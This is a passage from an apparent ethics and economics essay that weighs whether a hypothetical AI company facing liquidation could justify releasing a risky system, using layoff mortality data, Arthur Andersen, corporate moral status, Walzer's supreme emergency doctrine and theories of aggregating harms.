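If all 5,000 of the example firm's staff were men, and Gathmann and colleagues' rate applied to them, the liquidation would lead to about 55 deaths. If each employee lost 1 to 1.5 years of life, as in the Pennsylvania estimate, the total would be 5,000 to 7,500 years. These losses are in the same range as the 100 expected deaths in the million-person version of the gamble, but far below the 800,000 in the other version.

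The comparison overstates the firm's case. Many of the Pennsylvanians had lost secure, long-term jobs in a depressed region, while AI engineers have rare skills and several rich companies bidding for them. If lost earnings cause much of the effect, people who quickly find well-paid work should suffer less of it. Some of the deaths can also be prevented without letting the firm endanger the public. Across American counties between 1995 and 2010, more generous unemployment insurance reduced suicides after mass layoffs. Still, the risk of these deaths is a real consideration in a company's favour, and it would be a stronger one if the staff had nowhere else to work.

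### Suppliers and customers

When a firm fails, its suppliers lose the money it owes them and its future orders. Society loses less if a supplier can sell to somebody else, and more if the supplier has built machinery that fits only the failed firm's products. A small supplier that depends on a single customer may go bankrupt too, and then its own staff and creditors suffer losses.

A failed company's market value may understate what its customers lose. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year for scheduling software that saves it $5 million. The hospital gains $4 million a year, none of which appears in the software company's profits. If the company fails, the hospital might find a rival program that saves it $4.5 million for the same price. It would then lose only $500,000 a year, plus the trouble of switching. The loss to customers therefore depends mainly on how good the next-best product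 is. If the only maker of a vital drug fails, the result could be disastrous for patients even if the company was worth very little.

### Arthur Andersen

The most famous recent corporate failure is that of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, which had about 85,000 staff at the start of 2002. It had audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and its employees had shredded documents about Enron. Federal prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing listed American companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

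Most of Andersen's staff had never worked on Enron's accounts, and many lost jobs, savings or both. Much of the firm's capability survived, however, because partners and whole offices moved to the four remaining large firms, often taking their clients, and listed companies found new auditors. The more lasting damage was probably to competition, because a large company that needs an auditor now has four obvious candidates instead of five.

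After Arthur Andersen collapsed, many lawyers came to believe that a criminal charge could destroy a company. Gabriel Markoff tested this belief in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013). He looked at publicly traded companies convicted of crimes in the United States between 2001 and 2010, and found none that had failed because of its conviction.

Markoff's finding doesn't prove that prosecution is harmless. Prosecutors may have spared the most fragile companies by settling with them instead, and a conviction harms a company differently from running out of cash. Andersen was also unusually vulnerable, since an auditor sells little except its reputation and its clients could leave at once. But judges and regulators hear far more predictions of corporate failure than they see come true, and Markoff's study is a good reason to distrust such predictions, especially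 when they come from a company that wants lenient treatment.

### The account of a frontier AI developer

Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025 but $42 billion in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. In the first half of 2026, it had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to the Hindustan Times.

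Much of the gap between the operating loss and the total loss in 2025 is probably not cash. When a private company's valuation jumps, accounting rules can require it to record a loss on securities that investors may convert into shares, even though it has spent no money. The operating figures and spending commitments are therefore better guides to the risk of insolvency than the total loss.

Anthropic's $895 billion in computing commitments include at least $110 billion due to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion due to SpaceX by 2029. The SpaceX contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

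If Anthropic failed, SpaceX would lose the rent but would still have the chips, which it could lease to another tenant. If the new tenant paid two-thirds of the price, SpaceX would receive about $1 billion a month less, but the tenant would get cheaper computing. Society would lose much more if the chips sat idle, which is most likely if demand for AI has fallen everywhere.

The staff could move even more easily than the chips. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that California does not enforce clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor, and that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023 after the board dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of a frontier AI company's staff could apparently change employers within days. Trout adds that algorithms, brands and know-how are often hard to sell after a default.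 Investors in a failed AI company could therefore lose nearly everything while most of its knowledge survived at other companies.

Customers could also switch to other suppliers. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, the Los Angeles Times reports, and neither is tied to a long-term contract. Their freedom to leave endangers Anthropic, but it also suggests that they could manage without it. NDTV Profit notes that the major cloud providers, on which Anthropic relies for computing, compete with it through their own AI models. They would be obvious buyers of its assets if it failed.

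So the social loss from one developer's failure is probably far below its market value, as long as the rest of the industry stays healthy. Customers would have to spend time and money replacing its products, and the market might lose a competitor that had kept prices down or quality up. These losses matter, but to claim a loss in the trillions, the company would have to show that its failure would cause other firms to fail too.

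### Could one failure start a financial crisis?

Suppose a $2 trillion AI company stops paying its bills. Data centre owners who borrowed heavily because they expected its rent can no longer repay their loans. The banks, insurers and pension funds that lent to them lose money and become reluctant to lend to anyone else. Investors wonder whether other AI companies can keep their promises, share prices fall across the market, and households that feel poorer spend less. Building firms and chip factories that have never dealt with the company start laying people off.

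Something like this happened in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Other institutions stopped trusting one another, and a recession that had already begun became much worse. US unemployment rose by 4.6 percentage points between 2007 and 2009. If an AI developer's collapse could do comparable damage, the 5,000 jobs lost at the example firm would be few compared with the millions lost elsewhere, and the social loss could exceed the firm's entire market value. The loss from the firm's failure looks far larger on this argument than on any other.

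But a large company can fail without causing a crisis. The Nasdaq index fell by almost 80% between 2000 and 2002, and WorldCom, a telephone company, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Yet the recession of 2001 was mild. Most people who lost money on technology shares had bought them with their own savings, so they became poorer but did not default on debts. Lehman, by contrast, had financed itself with short-term loans from other institutions, which all wanted their money back at once.

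An AI developer financed mainly by shareholders looks more like the technology companies of 2000. But other companies may have borrowed money because they expect payments under its contracts. It matters how much debt depends on those payments and whether the lenders could survive without them. We can't judge either from a headline commitment of $895 billion, because the money falls due over many years and Amazon could lose its share of it without failing.

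One risky release would also probably not prevent the crisis. If demand for AI had collapsed, other developers would be in trouble too, and saving one would not restore demand for the data centres. If demand was strong, rivals would want the failed company's chips and staff, which should limit the damage. The argument is strongest between these extremes, when panic about a single company could spread even though the industry was basically sound.

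In that situation, a government could lend the company money or guarantee its payments. The day after Lehman failed, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion in return for a government stake of almost 80%. AIG's creditors were repaid, but its shareholders lost most of their investment. Such a rescue costs taxpayers money and may encourage recklessness, but it protects the economy without exposing the public to a dangerous product.

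Evidence from the 2007–2009 recession in the United States counts against any argument by the company that financial crises kill people. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives versus Livelihoods*, compared areas that the recession hit hard with areas that it hit less. For each additional percentage point of unemployment, the local death rate fell by 0.5%. A rise in unemployment as large as the national one would therefore lower the annual death rate by 2.3% for at least ten years. About 2.4 million Americans died each year at the time, so this amounts to more than 50,000 fewer deaths a year.

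Deaths can fall when the economy slows even if losing a job shortens the life of the person who loses it. About three-quarters of the deaths avoided were among people aged 65 and over, most of whom had no job to lose. The air became cleaner as factories and traffic slowed down, which explains at least a fifth of the fall in deaths and possibly all of it.

Finkelstein and colleagues compare regions, so they cannot detect harm that struck the whole country at once, such as the effect of a stock market crash on people's health. An AI crash might do this kind of harm. They also cite research on almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which associates small recessions with fewer deaths and large ones with more. A company therefore cannot estimate the deaths from its failure by multiplying the number of people thrown out of work by the death rate after layoffs. It would have to argue that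 its failure would cause an unusually deep recession, and the depth of a recession is the hardest part to predict.

### Why owners near insolvency gamble

Even a company that understood all these figures would have reason to misuse them. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they have invested. Few people would buy shares without this rule, but it makes some dangers look smaller to the company than they are.

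Suppose a company worth $100 million runs a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a safety system that removes the danger for $1 million a year is a bargain for society. But the company can lose at most $100 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and its shareholders are better off without the safety system.

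Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in the 1980s as the "judgment proof problem", in which people who could never pay for the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company (it did not fund his article), reports strong evidence of the effect in studies of environmental liability. But he also says that a company that expects to lose its assets anyway may spend them freely on safety, because the money would otherwise go to the victims. Shavell replies that this matters less when an accident is less likely, so it offers little reassurance about a chance of 1 in 10,000.

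The temptation grows as insolvency approaches. Imagine a company with assets of $100 million and debts of $100 million. If it closes today, the lenders get everything and the shareholders get nothing. It could instead try a project with a 10% chance of gaining $50 million and a 90% chance of losing $20 million. On average the project loses $13 million. But the shareholders keep the $50 million if it succeeds, while the lenders bear the $20 million loss if it fails, so the shareholders want to go ahead. Their calculation would be the same if the project also had a small chance of killing strangers.

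The example firm's shareholders are in much the same position. Liquidation would cost them most or all of their investment, and because they have limited liability, a disaster would leave them little worse off financially. If the disaster killed everyone, they would die too. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is roughly the risk an American runs on the roads each year, and people accept that risk without the prospect of a share of $2 trillion.

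Companies do not always behave like these imaginary shareholders. Managers have reputations to protect and may fear prison, and lenders often restrict risky projects in their contracts. Trout also notes that a company that wants to survive takes more care as the threat of ruinous liability grows. An AI developer with a trillion dollars of shareholders' money to lose has a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe. It has much less reason if it expects to fail anyway, and less still if it hopes for a government rescue.

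Trout asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, about the largest sum he thought commercial insurers could cover. In 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at around $60 billion, he thought such a bill could plausibly bankrupt the smaller developers, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money. Now that it has held its share offering, Anthropic could probably pay. The disasters in the running example would do far more damage. If one killed a million people and the example firm still sold for its full $2 trillion, each victim's family would receive at most $2 million, even if the firm's lenders got nothing. Few buyers would pay close to that price for the company that had caused the disaster, so the families would bear most of the loss.

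## Whether a corporation's death is a harm in itself

When the example firm fails, its investors lose money, its staff lose pay and its customers lose a product. Suppose a rich donor makes up for all these losses. She repays the shareholders and lenders, finds the 5,000 employees jobs they like just as much, and gives the customers a replacement that works equally well. The firm then dissolves. If something bad has still happened, the firm's death is a harm in itself, and the firm can also cite that harm when defending the risk it imposes on the public.

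Most of us would struggle to say how a company's death could be a harm in itself. But many philosophers think a company is an agent, meaning it can hold beliefs, want things and act on them. If they are right, a company may have interests of its own, and perhaps a claim to survive.

### From agency to interests

Peter French, an American philosopher, argued in 1979 that companies act in their own right. A company has rules about who may decide what, and French held that when employees follow those rules, their acts can count as intentional acts of the company. For example, when a purchasing manager signs an order for steel, the company buys the steel.

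Christian List and Philip Pettit, two leading defenders of group agency, reject the sceptical view that "the company decided" is only shorthand for what its directors decided. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a factory if and only if the site is safe and the factory would make a profit. Anna believes both. Ben thinks the site is safe but the factory would lose money, and Carla thinks it would make money but the site is unsafe. If they vote on the plan itself, it loses by two to one. But if the company's rules make them vote on each reason separately, both pass by two to one, and the company builds a factory that two of its three directors oppose. That decision seems to be the company's rather than the directors'. As Briggs explains in *The normative standing of group agents* (2012), List and Pettit conclude that groups literally have beliefs and desires, though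 they would give groups fewer rights than individuals.

According to Silver (2018), in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, anyone who accepts this much should also accept that companies have interests. An agent acts for reasons, and it can have a reason to do something only if it has an end that the act might serve. Whatever has ends can succeed or fail in reaching them, so things can go well or badly for it. Silver adds that a company's good can differ from that of its members. An investment might pay off only after every current shareholder, employee and customer has gone, and it would still be good for the company. (It would presumably also be good for whoever owned the shares by then, so the example doesn't quite isolate a benefit that belongs to nobody else.)

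Even if a company has interests, they might not matter morally. Silver therefore considers five accounts of moral status, which a thing has if its interests count for their own sake. The accounts respectively require having ends, being able to reason about what to do, caring about something, feeling pleasure and pain, and being conscious. He argues that anyone who believes companies are agents should think they might qualify under all five.

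The account of moral status that a company can most easily satisfy is also the least useful to it. Paul Taylor, an environmental philosopher, thought that anything with a good of its own deserves some respect, including plants and microbes. But Silver points out that the ends of a rhododendron need not count as much as those of a relative. Qualifying for respect on Taylor's account therefore gives a company very little to weigh against a human death.

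The more demanding accounts would give a company higher moral status if it met them, but it has trouble doing so. Agnieszka Jaworska, for instance, holds that full moral status depends on being able to care about things, and that caring involves emotions such as joy and grief. Silver doubts that emotions are essential. In people, emotions make some things important and organise the rest of life around those things, and he suggests that a company's values could play the same role by guiding whom it hires and where it invests. That is a reasonable account of how a company stays focused, but it seems to leave out what makes grief bad for the person who feels it.

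### Whether anything can be bad for a company

The usual reply to this is that only beings with experiences can be harmed. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, accept that organisations are agents but deny that an organisation's life can go better or worse in a way that matters morally. On their view, only conscious beings have welfare, and a company such as Standard Oil is not conscious. Welfare requires consciousness if it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. It also requires consciousness if it includes friendships and projects, provided that these benefit only someone who feels positively about them.

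Silver answers that it is hard for us to tell whether a company is conscious. We assume that other people have experiences because they resemble us, and a company doesn't resemble us. Someone who walks round an office and finds no corporate feelings may be like a surgeon who looks inside a brain and finds no thoughts. He thinks it would be reckless to assume that companies feel nothing, since we could be wronging a whole class of beings.

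Uncertainty about whether companies have minds does little to justify letting one endanger people. We have at best a faint suspicion that liquidation hurts the company itself, and no doubt that a disaster would hurt the public. Caution about unknown minds is a reason to treat companies decently when that requires little sacrifice, but a poor reason to risk people's lives.

Another defence of companies' moral standing doesn't require consciousness. *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (Vaidya, 2025) argues that intelligence tied to preferences is enough for moral standing, and that companies have both. But a chess program also seems to have some intelligence and something like a preference for winning, and nobody thinks we harm it by switching it off mid-game. A defender could reply that the program is too simple, but would then have to explain why it is worse to frustrate a more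 complicated system of preferences if nobody experiences the frustration as unpleasant.

### From interests to survival

Even if companies have interests that matter, survival may not be among them. Silver himself doesn't claim that it is. He observes that people value being alive, whereas companies seem to value survival only as a means to something else, and a company may quickly agree to a takeover that will break it up for a high enough price. He suggests that this may be why dissolving a company doesn't seem regrettable in the way an animal's death does.

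The example firm could object that it obviously wants to survive, since it is prepared to risk a million lives to do so. But whether its death is a separate harm depends on why it wants to survive. If it aims to make money for its shareholders, liquidation defeats that aim, but the shareholders' losses have already been counted. If it aims to cure a disease, another organisation may cure it instead. Only a company that wanted to exist for its own sake would have a separate complaint, and it isn't clear why anyone would found or invest in one.

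A right to survive also doesn't imply a right to harm other people in order to survive. A man with failing kidneys has a right to life, but he may not take a kidney from a stranger who refuses to give it. If a company had the same right to life, its creditors might need a better reason to push it into liquidation, but it still wouldn't follow that the company may endanger the public to stay open.

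### Rights that serve the members

We seem to owe companies things, which is puzzling if they lack welfare. Lovett and Riedener imagine that you promise the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme by October but go on holiday instead. You seem to have wronged the university. You can't simply have wronged the administrator who accepted the promise, because you would still have to keep it if she had left. You also couldn't put things right by restocking the wine collections of the university's staff.

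Lovett and Riedener explain this by people's interest in doing things well together. Someone who runs a good restaurant with her friends enjoys their company and takes pride in her cooking, but she also benefits from being part of what the group achieves. Breaking a promise to an organisation makes it harder for the group to succeed, so it wrongs the current members. We should therefore treat organisations in some respects as if we had duties to them, although strictly we owe those duties to people.

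This view identifies a loss that the rich donor might fail to repair. She can find 5,000 engineers equally good jobs, but she can't let them finish what they started together. Some would mind this more than the loss of pay. On this view, however, an interest creates a claim only if it greatly outweighs the legitimate interests on the other side. Lovett and Riedener think it would be wrong to break up Nike for little reason. Standard Oil was the great project of John D. Rockefeller's life, but they think his interest in keeping it together weighed less than other people's interest in fair competition and cheaper oil. If those interests can outweigh a founder's attachment to his company, the public's interest in protection from mass death surely can too.

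Members also benefit only if they take part willingly, so an enslaved chef gains nothing of this kind from the restaurant's success. An engineer who had come to think the next release too dangerous but stayed for the salary would lose less from the firm's closure than a colleague who believed in the firm's work.

### The reductio

Since the early work of the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson, philosophers have worried that corporate moral agency leads to absurd conclusions. If a company is a moral agent, it has moral rights, including a right to life and perhaps a right to vote. Nobody believes that Standard Oil had a right to life when the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, so on this argument a company can't be a moral agent. Rejecting a claim because it has absurd consequences is called a reductio ad absurdum.

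Donaldson avoids the conclusion by separating moral agents from moral persons. In his view, companies are moral agents, so we can hold them responsible for what they do, but not moral persons, so they lack many of the rights that people have. Silver also avoids the conclusion, though he grants that companies have moral status. He thinks a being's rights depend on what it is like and what it cares about, so a company might have a strong claim to its trade secrets but no claim to life.

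Lovett and Riedener are sceptical of any theory that gives organisations some moral claims because they are agents but denies them a right to life. Breaking a promise to an agent interferes with its agency, but destroying the agent interferes with it far more. If breaking the promise wrongs the organisation itself, it is hard to see why destroying it would not. They avoid this problem by denying that organisations have any moral status.

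Their objection leaves part of Donaldson's position intact, because rights and responsibility don't always go together. Babies have a right to life but aren't responsible for anything. Conversely, a company could be responsible for its oil spills, because faulty decisions within it caused them, without having a life that it would be bad for it to lose. The reductio therefore counts more against giving companies a right to life than against blaming them.

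In any case, insisting on its own agency is awkward for a company pleading necessity. If it is enough of an agent to have a right to life, it is also enough of an agent to have duties, and one of the most basic is not to endanger strangers for one's own benefit.

### What people do with companies

Companies House removes hundreds of thousands of companies from the British register each year, many of them dormant or never used. In 2023 Twitter, Inc. ceased to exist when it merged into another company, X Corp., and the news emerged from a court filing. Users who had mourned the old Twitter were upset about the website, not the legal person. The example is weak evidence about corporate death in the full sense because the organisation outlived the legal person.

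Penalties are better evidence, since the company doesn't agree to them. Under article 131-39 of the French Penal Code, a court can dissolve a company if its founders created it to commit the crime, or if somebody diverted it from its proper purpose to commit a serious crime. France abolished the death penalty in 1981 and has banned it in its constitution since 2007, yet French lawyers evidently don't consider dissolving a company barbaric. In the United States, federal sentencing guidelines direct judges to set the fine for an organisation that operates mainly for criminal purposes high enough to take everything it owns, up to the legal maximum.

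Prosecutors hesitate to destroy companies, especially since the collapse of Arthur Andersen, but the reasons they give concern people. As a matter of policy, the US Justice Department asks them to consider the effect on the public and any disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders, employees and others not shown to be at fault. It doesn't ask them to consider what the company itself would lose.

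General agreement can be mistaken. For centuries most people saw little wrong with slavery, and many still see little wrong with the way we treat farm animals. But slaves protested, and animals struggle and cry out, so people who ignored them were ignoring evidence. Nothing comparable happens when the owners of a solvent company vote to close it. If companies are agents, the vote is presumably the company's own decision to end its life, yet nobody tries to talk the owners out of it for the company's sake. People who object usually do so for the sake of the staff, the customers or the town.

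### The value of institutions

Some things seem worth preserving even if they have no welfare. Most of us would think it bad if the *Mona Lisa* burned, though the painting can't suffer. Lovett and Riedener think group agency is also worth preserving in this way, because they regard such an elaborate form of action as valuable in itself. An orphanage, for example, can look after thousands of children over a century, which no individual could do.

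The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and argued that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if we could replace it with something slightly better. His examples included his own Oxford college. If he was right, the donor can't make up for a firm's death just by funding an equally good one. This is probably the best argument that a company's dissolution is bad in itself, since it doesn't depend on the company having feelings.

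The idea that a corporation's death is a harm in itself applies to some companies far more than others. A family bakery that has used the same recipes for 200 years, or an orchestra with a distinctive sound, may embody skills and habits that vanish if the members scatter, while a shell company that holds one bank account has no such skills or habits to lose. Frontier AI developers fall in between. They are young, and much of their knowledge could move to rivals with their staff, but a research group that works unusually well together is an achievement and can be hard to rebuild.

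People do take risks to save such things. During the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, firefighters climbed the burning north tower to stop its collapse, which could have brought down much of the cathedral. Many Parisians thought it was worth the danger. But the firefighters were trained and knew the risk, and their commanders had cleared the public away. No one would have approved of a plan to save the cathedral by exposing a million Parisians to a hidden chance of death. Such a plan would wrongly put a building ahead of people's lives, a mistake similar to that of the captain who saves paintings instead of passengers.

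### Supreme emergency

The survival of a political community may carry much more weight than a corporation's. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that it is almost always wrong for a country to deliberately kill enemy civilians to avoid defeat, but he allows an exception for what he calls a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind that threatens the community's existence. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the early years of the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had few other ways to strike at Germany. Walzer thought that bombing civilians was no longer justified once the danger of defeat had receded.

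Walzer doesn't extend this permission to individuals: a man whose life is in danger may not kill an innocent bystander to save himself. But if the survival of a group can justify such a killing, a company might argue that it is the right kind of group.

That depends on what gives a political community its special importance. Walzer emphasises its members' shared way of life, which their ancestors developed and which they will pass on to their children. Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, responds to critics who accuse Walzer of valuing communities above individuals. On Reiner's reading, Walzer values the community for what it does for its members. It shapes their identities and moral outlook, which gives each of them an interest of the highest order in belonging to a self-governing community.

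A company does little of this. People join it as adults with their identities largely formed, and they often leave after a few years for a better offer. They don't usually raise their children in it. When it closes, they keep their language, their citizenship, their families and the protection of the police. Some employees get the strongest sense of purpose they have known from a company and can grieve deeply when it closes, but they can go on living by the same values somewhere else.

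The danger also has to be horrifying, and the end of a state is not always horrifying enough to be a supreme emergency. Czechoslovakia dissolved itself peacefully at the end of 1992, and its people became citizens of the Czech Republic or Slovakia with their rights largely intact. In 1940, by contrast, Britain's leaders feared that their country would fall to a regime that murdered and enslaved people it had conquered. Liquidating a company is much closer to what happened to Czechoslovakia, and milder, since the employees keep the same citizenship.

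Some corporations are harder cases than an AI developer. Corporations owned by Alaska Natives, for example, hold about 44 million acres of land under a 1971 law. If one of them went bankrupt and lost its land, a community could lose hunting grounds and sacred places that its people had used for thousands of years. A plea on behalf of that corporation would deserve a serious hearing, but its force would come from the community and its attachment to the land. The plea would be just as strong if a trust or a tribal government held the title.

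The doctrine of supreme emergency is disputed even for states. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends it partly because it is tightly limited, and anyone who defends it on that basis has good reason not to extend it to commercial failure. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers what would happen if the doctrine applied neutrally, so that a country's enemies could use it too. This is also an uncomfortable question for an AI developer that claims the exemption, because its rivals could claim it as well.

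Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, criticises Walzer for limiting the idea of supreme emergency to intentional killing. Neu argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people. This doesn't settle the example firm's case, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster is much less certain than the deaths Neu is discussing. But it suggests that not intending to kill anyone wouldn't be enough to free the firm from the doctrine's demands.

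Walzer's argument may even count against the firm. If the survival of political communities is among the highest values, that is a strong reason not to risk a disaster that could destroy them. A disaster that killed all 8 billion people would destroy every political community, and one that killed a million could destroy a small nation.

### The most generous view

If a company had the full moral status of a human being, which most of the evidence counts against, the example firm's liquidation would add one death to the 55 or so that the job losses might cause at worst. The total would be about 56, fewer than the 100 expected deaths in the million-person version of the gamble.

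We don't give a brilliant surgeon a greater right to life than the patient in the next bed, so it would be strange to count a firm as worth more than one person on the grounds that it is more intelligent or more capable than any of us.

The firm has a better argument based on its potential lifespan, since a company can outlive any human being. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, reputedly began work in 578 and stayed independent until 2006. If the example firm would otherwise have lasted as long, liquidation would shorten its life by about 1,400 years. If each member of the public had 40 years left to live, 100 expected deaths would mean 4,000 lost years of life. In the version with 8 billion potential victims, the loss would be 32 million years.

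## Whether money and jobs can be added up against deaths

Even if the example firm counts as a person, its liquidation adds only one death to the case for the release. The liquidation mostly destroys money and jobs, and nobody who loses money or a job loses as much as someone who dies. So the firm has to argue that many smaller losses, added together, can be worse than some deaths. Philosophers call this "aggregation" and disagree about when it is legitimate.

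### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, described the best-known example against aggregation in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). During a World Cup match, equipment falls on a technician called Jones in a television station's transmitter room. It crushes his hand and gives him extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes. If they wait until the match ends, he will suffer for another hour. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

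Under Scanlon's contractualism, we must be able to justify what we do to each person it affects, taken one at a time. Jones can complain of an hour of agony, while each viewer can complain only of missing some football. No viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's, and the viewers' complaints can't be combined, because no one person bears all their losses. An investor who loses $1,000 is in much the same position as a viewer. If a company let a stranger die to spare ten million such investors, it would prevent $10 billion in total losses, but no investor would have lost more than $1,000.

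However, a strict rule of one-to-one comparison has the odd result that we should save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis, since death is worse than paralysis. Scanlon allowed that harms somewhat less serious than death can sometimes be added up. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) went further and wrote that developing a specific moral theory out of the idea of justifying ourselves to others may well have been a mistake. But the case for switching off the transmitter doesn't depend on the theory, since plenty of people who have never heard of contractualism would switch it off.

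### Sore throats and legs

Frances Kamm, another American philosopher, argues that trivial benefits are irrelevant when lives are at stake. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Rationing irrelevant utilities and inter vs intrapersonal distribution* (2012) explains her example. Two people, Alan and Beth, will die without a serum, and there is enough to save only one. If we give it to Alan, we can also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks it would be unjust to choose Alan for that reason, and that we should hold a lottery. Curing a million sore throats would make no difference. But saving the third person's leg would be a relevant benefit.

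Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) argue in *How to count sore throats* that the reason is fairness. A coin toss gives Beth a 50% chance of living, and no number of sore throats is worth taking that chance away from her. They add that this explanation creates new problems for theories of aggregation, including some that seemed to handle Kamm's case well.

If Kamm is right, small financial losses can't even break a tie between options with equal expected deaths. Suppose the example firm's liquidation and its release would each lead to 100 expected deaths. The firm could not then argue that the release is better because it also saves millions of shareholders a little money each.

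### Claims close enough to count

Kamm leaves us needing a way to distinguish harms like a sore throat from harms like losing a leg. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a rule called "Aggregate Relevant Claims". A person's claim to help is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. We count a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the claims that count, giving more weight to stronger ones, and choose the option with the larger total.

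On Voorhoeve's rule, a health manager who must choose between saving a young man from fatal appendicitis and preventing other people from becoming paraplegic should prevent the paraplegias if there are enough of them. If the alternative is to spare people a mild headache for a day, she should save the young man however many people have headaches. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, 64% gave both answers. Another 31% thought that no number of paraplegias or headaches could outweigh his life, and only 4% thought that enough of either could. The sample is not typical of the public, but the result suggests that the rule matches what many people think after some reflection.

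*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) offers a test for which claims count. Suppose you face the smaller loss, a stranger faces death, and you can prevent only one of the two, with nobody else able to help. Your claim is relevant if morality permits you to save yourself. You may save yourself from paraplegia, although it would be admirable to save the stranger instead, but not from a headache.

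Critics call the rule an ad hoc compromise. Voorhoeve replies that it respects two ideas most of us hold, that everyone's welfare matters equally and that each person has a separate life to lead. Critics also point out that the rule can make a choice depend on an option nobody will take. Suppose that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and that a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but that a finger is too minor to count against a life. If you can save either the thousand people or the billion fingers, then under the rule you should save the fingers. If you discover that you could save a dying woman instead, the fingers stop counting and you should save the thousand, even though the woman dies either way.

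Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. You may keep your spare room empty rather than take in a refugee. But if an old friend to whom you once promised the room asks for it, you may no longer keep it empty, though you may give it to the refugee instead. So the promise changes what you may do even if you don't fulfil it. The comparison makes the reversal look less strange, though still not quite natural.

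Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also defends partial aggregation and tries to derive it from the individual's point of view alone. If the derivation succeeds, it would matter to people who share Scanlon's starting point but can't accept that a million paralysed people count for less than one death.

### Lives for convenience

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, rejects any such cut-off and claims that enough mild headaches could outweigh a death. He argues that a large enough number of mutilations is worse than one death, a larger number of some lesser injury is worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. If each step is right and "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death.

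A company could build the same chain from financial losses. Suppose that 1,000 ruined livelihoods are worse than one death, that 100 lost jobs are worse than one ruined livelihood, and that 1,000 people losing $1,000 each is worse than one lost job. Then 100 million people losing $1,000 each, or $100 billion in all, is worse than one death. At these invented rates, $2 trillion in such losses would outweigh 20 deaths, and the company's case would be stronger still if fewer losses were enough at any step.

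Norcross's other argument concerns speed limits. A national limit of 50 mph would almost certainly save many American lives, but most people see nothing wrong with higher limits, whose main benefit is convenience. Anyone who would accept 50 mph faces the same question about 40 mph, 30 mph or a ban on private cars. Norcross concludes that nearly all of us already trade lives for small benefits to many people. Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, describes the same habit in American accident law, where life is said to be beyond price but is traded for goods as mundane as convenience. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches his conclusion about headaches with a different argument, in which millions of people each face a tiny risk of death.

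Norcross considers several ways in which speed limits might differ from killing one person to cure headaches. We can't name the people who die because of a higher limit, but a governor who bombs a city without knowing who is still alive there still kills people. Drivers choose the risk and benefit from faster roads, but children don't choose it, and exhaust fumes kill people who never go near a car. Some philosophers say that a legislature only lets road users die, which is less bad than killing them. Norcross answers that if killing is worse by some fixed factor, a proportionately larger benefit could still justify it. He adds that killing can't be infinitely worse, because then it would be wrong to kill one person to save everybody on Earth, including that person.

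These replies are strong and make it hard to believe that money and convenience *never* count against lives. But they help a company less than it might hope. Suppose a haulage firm can avoid bankruptcy only by sending its lorries down the motorway at 90 mph. We don't think it may do so just because the legislature has already traded some lives for speed. A speed limit applies to everyone, and although Norcross shows that some of its victims gain nothing from it, most of the people it endangers also get home sooner. The firm's lorries would endanger thousands of people, almost all of whom would gain nothing from its survival.

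### Investments, jobs and livelihoods

Voorhoeve designed his test for illnesses, but we can apply it to financial losses by asking what a person would have to give up to save a stranger.

An investor with $1 million might stand to lose $10,000 if a company failed. That loss is too small to count against a life, because she would have to ruin a $10,000 watch if that were the only way to save a drowning man. Similar reasoning applies to a programmer who would be out of work for a few months. She should stop to save a drowning man on her way to a meeting, even if she knows that her boss will fire her for being late.

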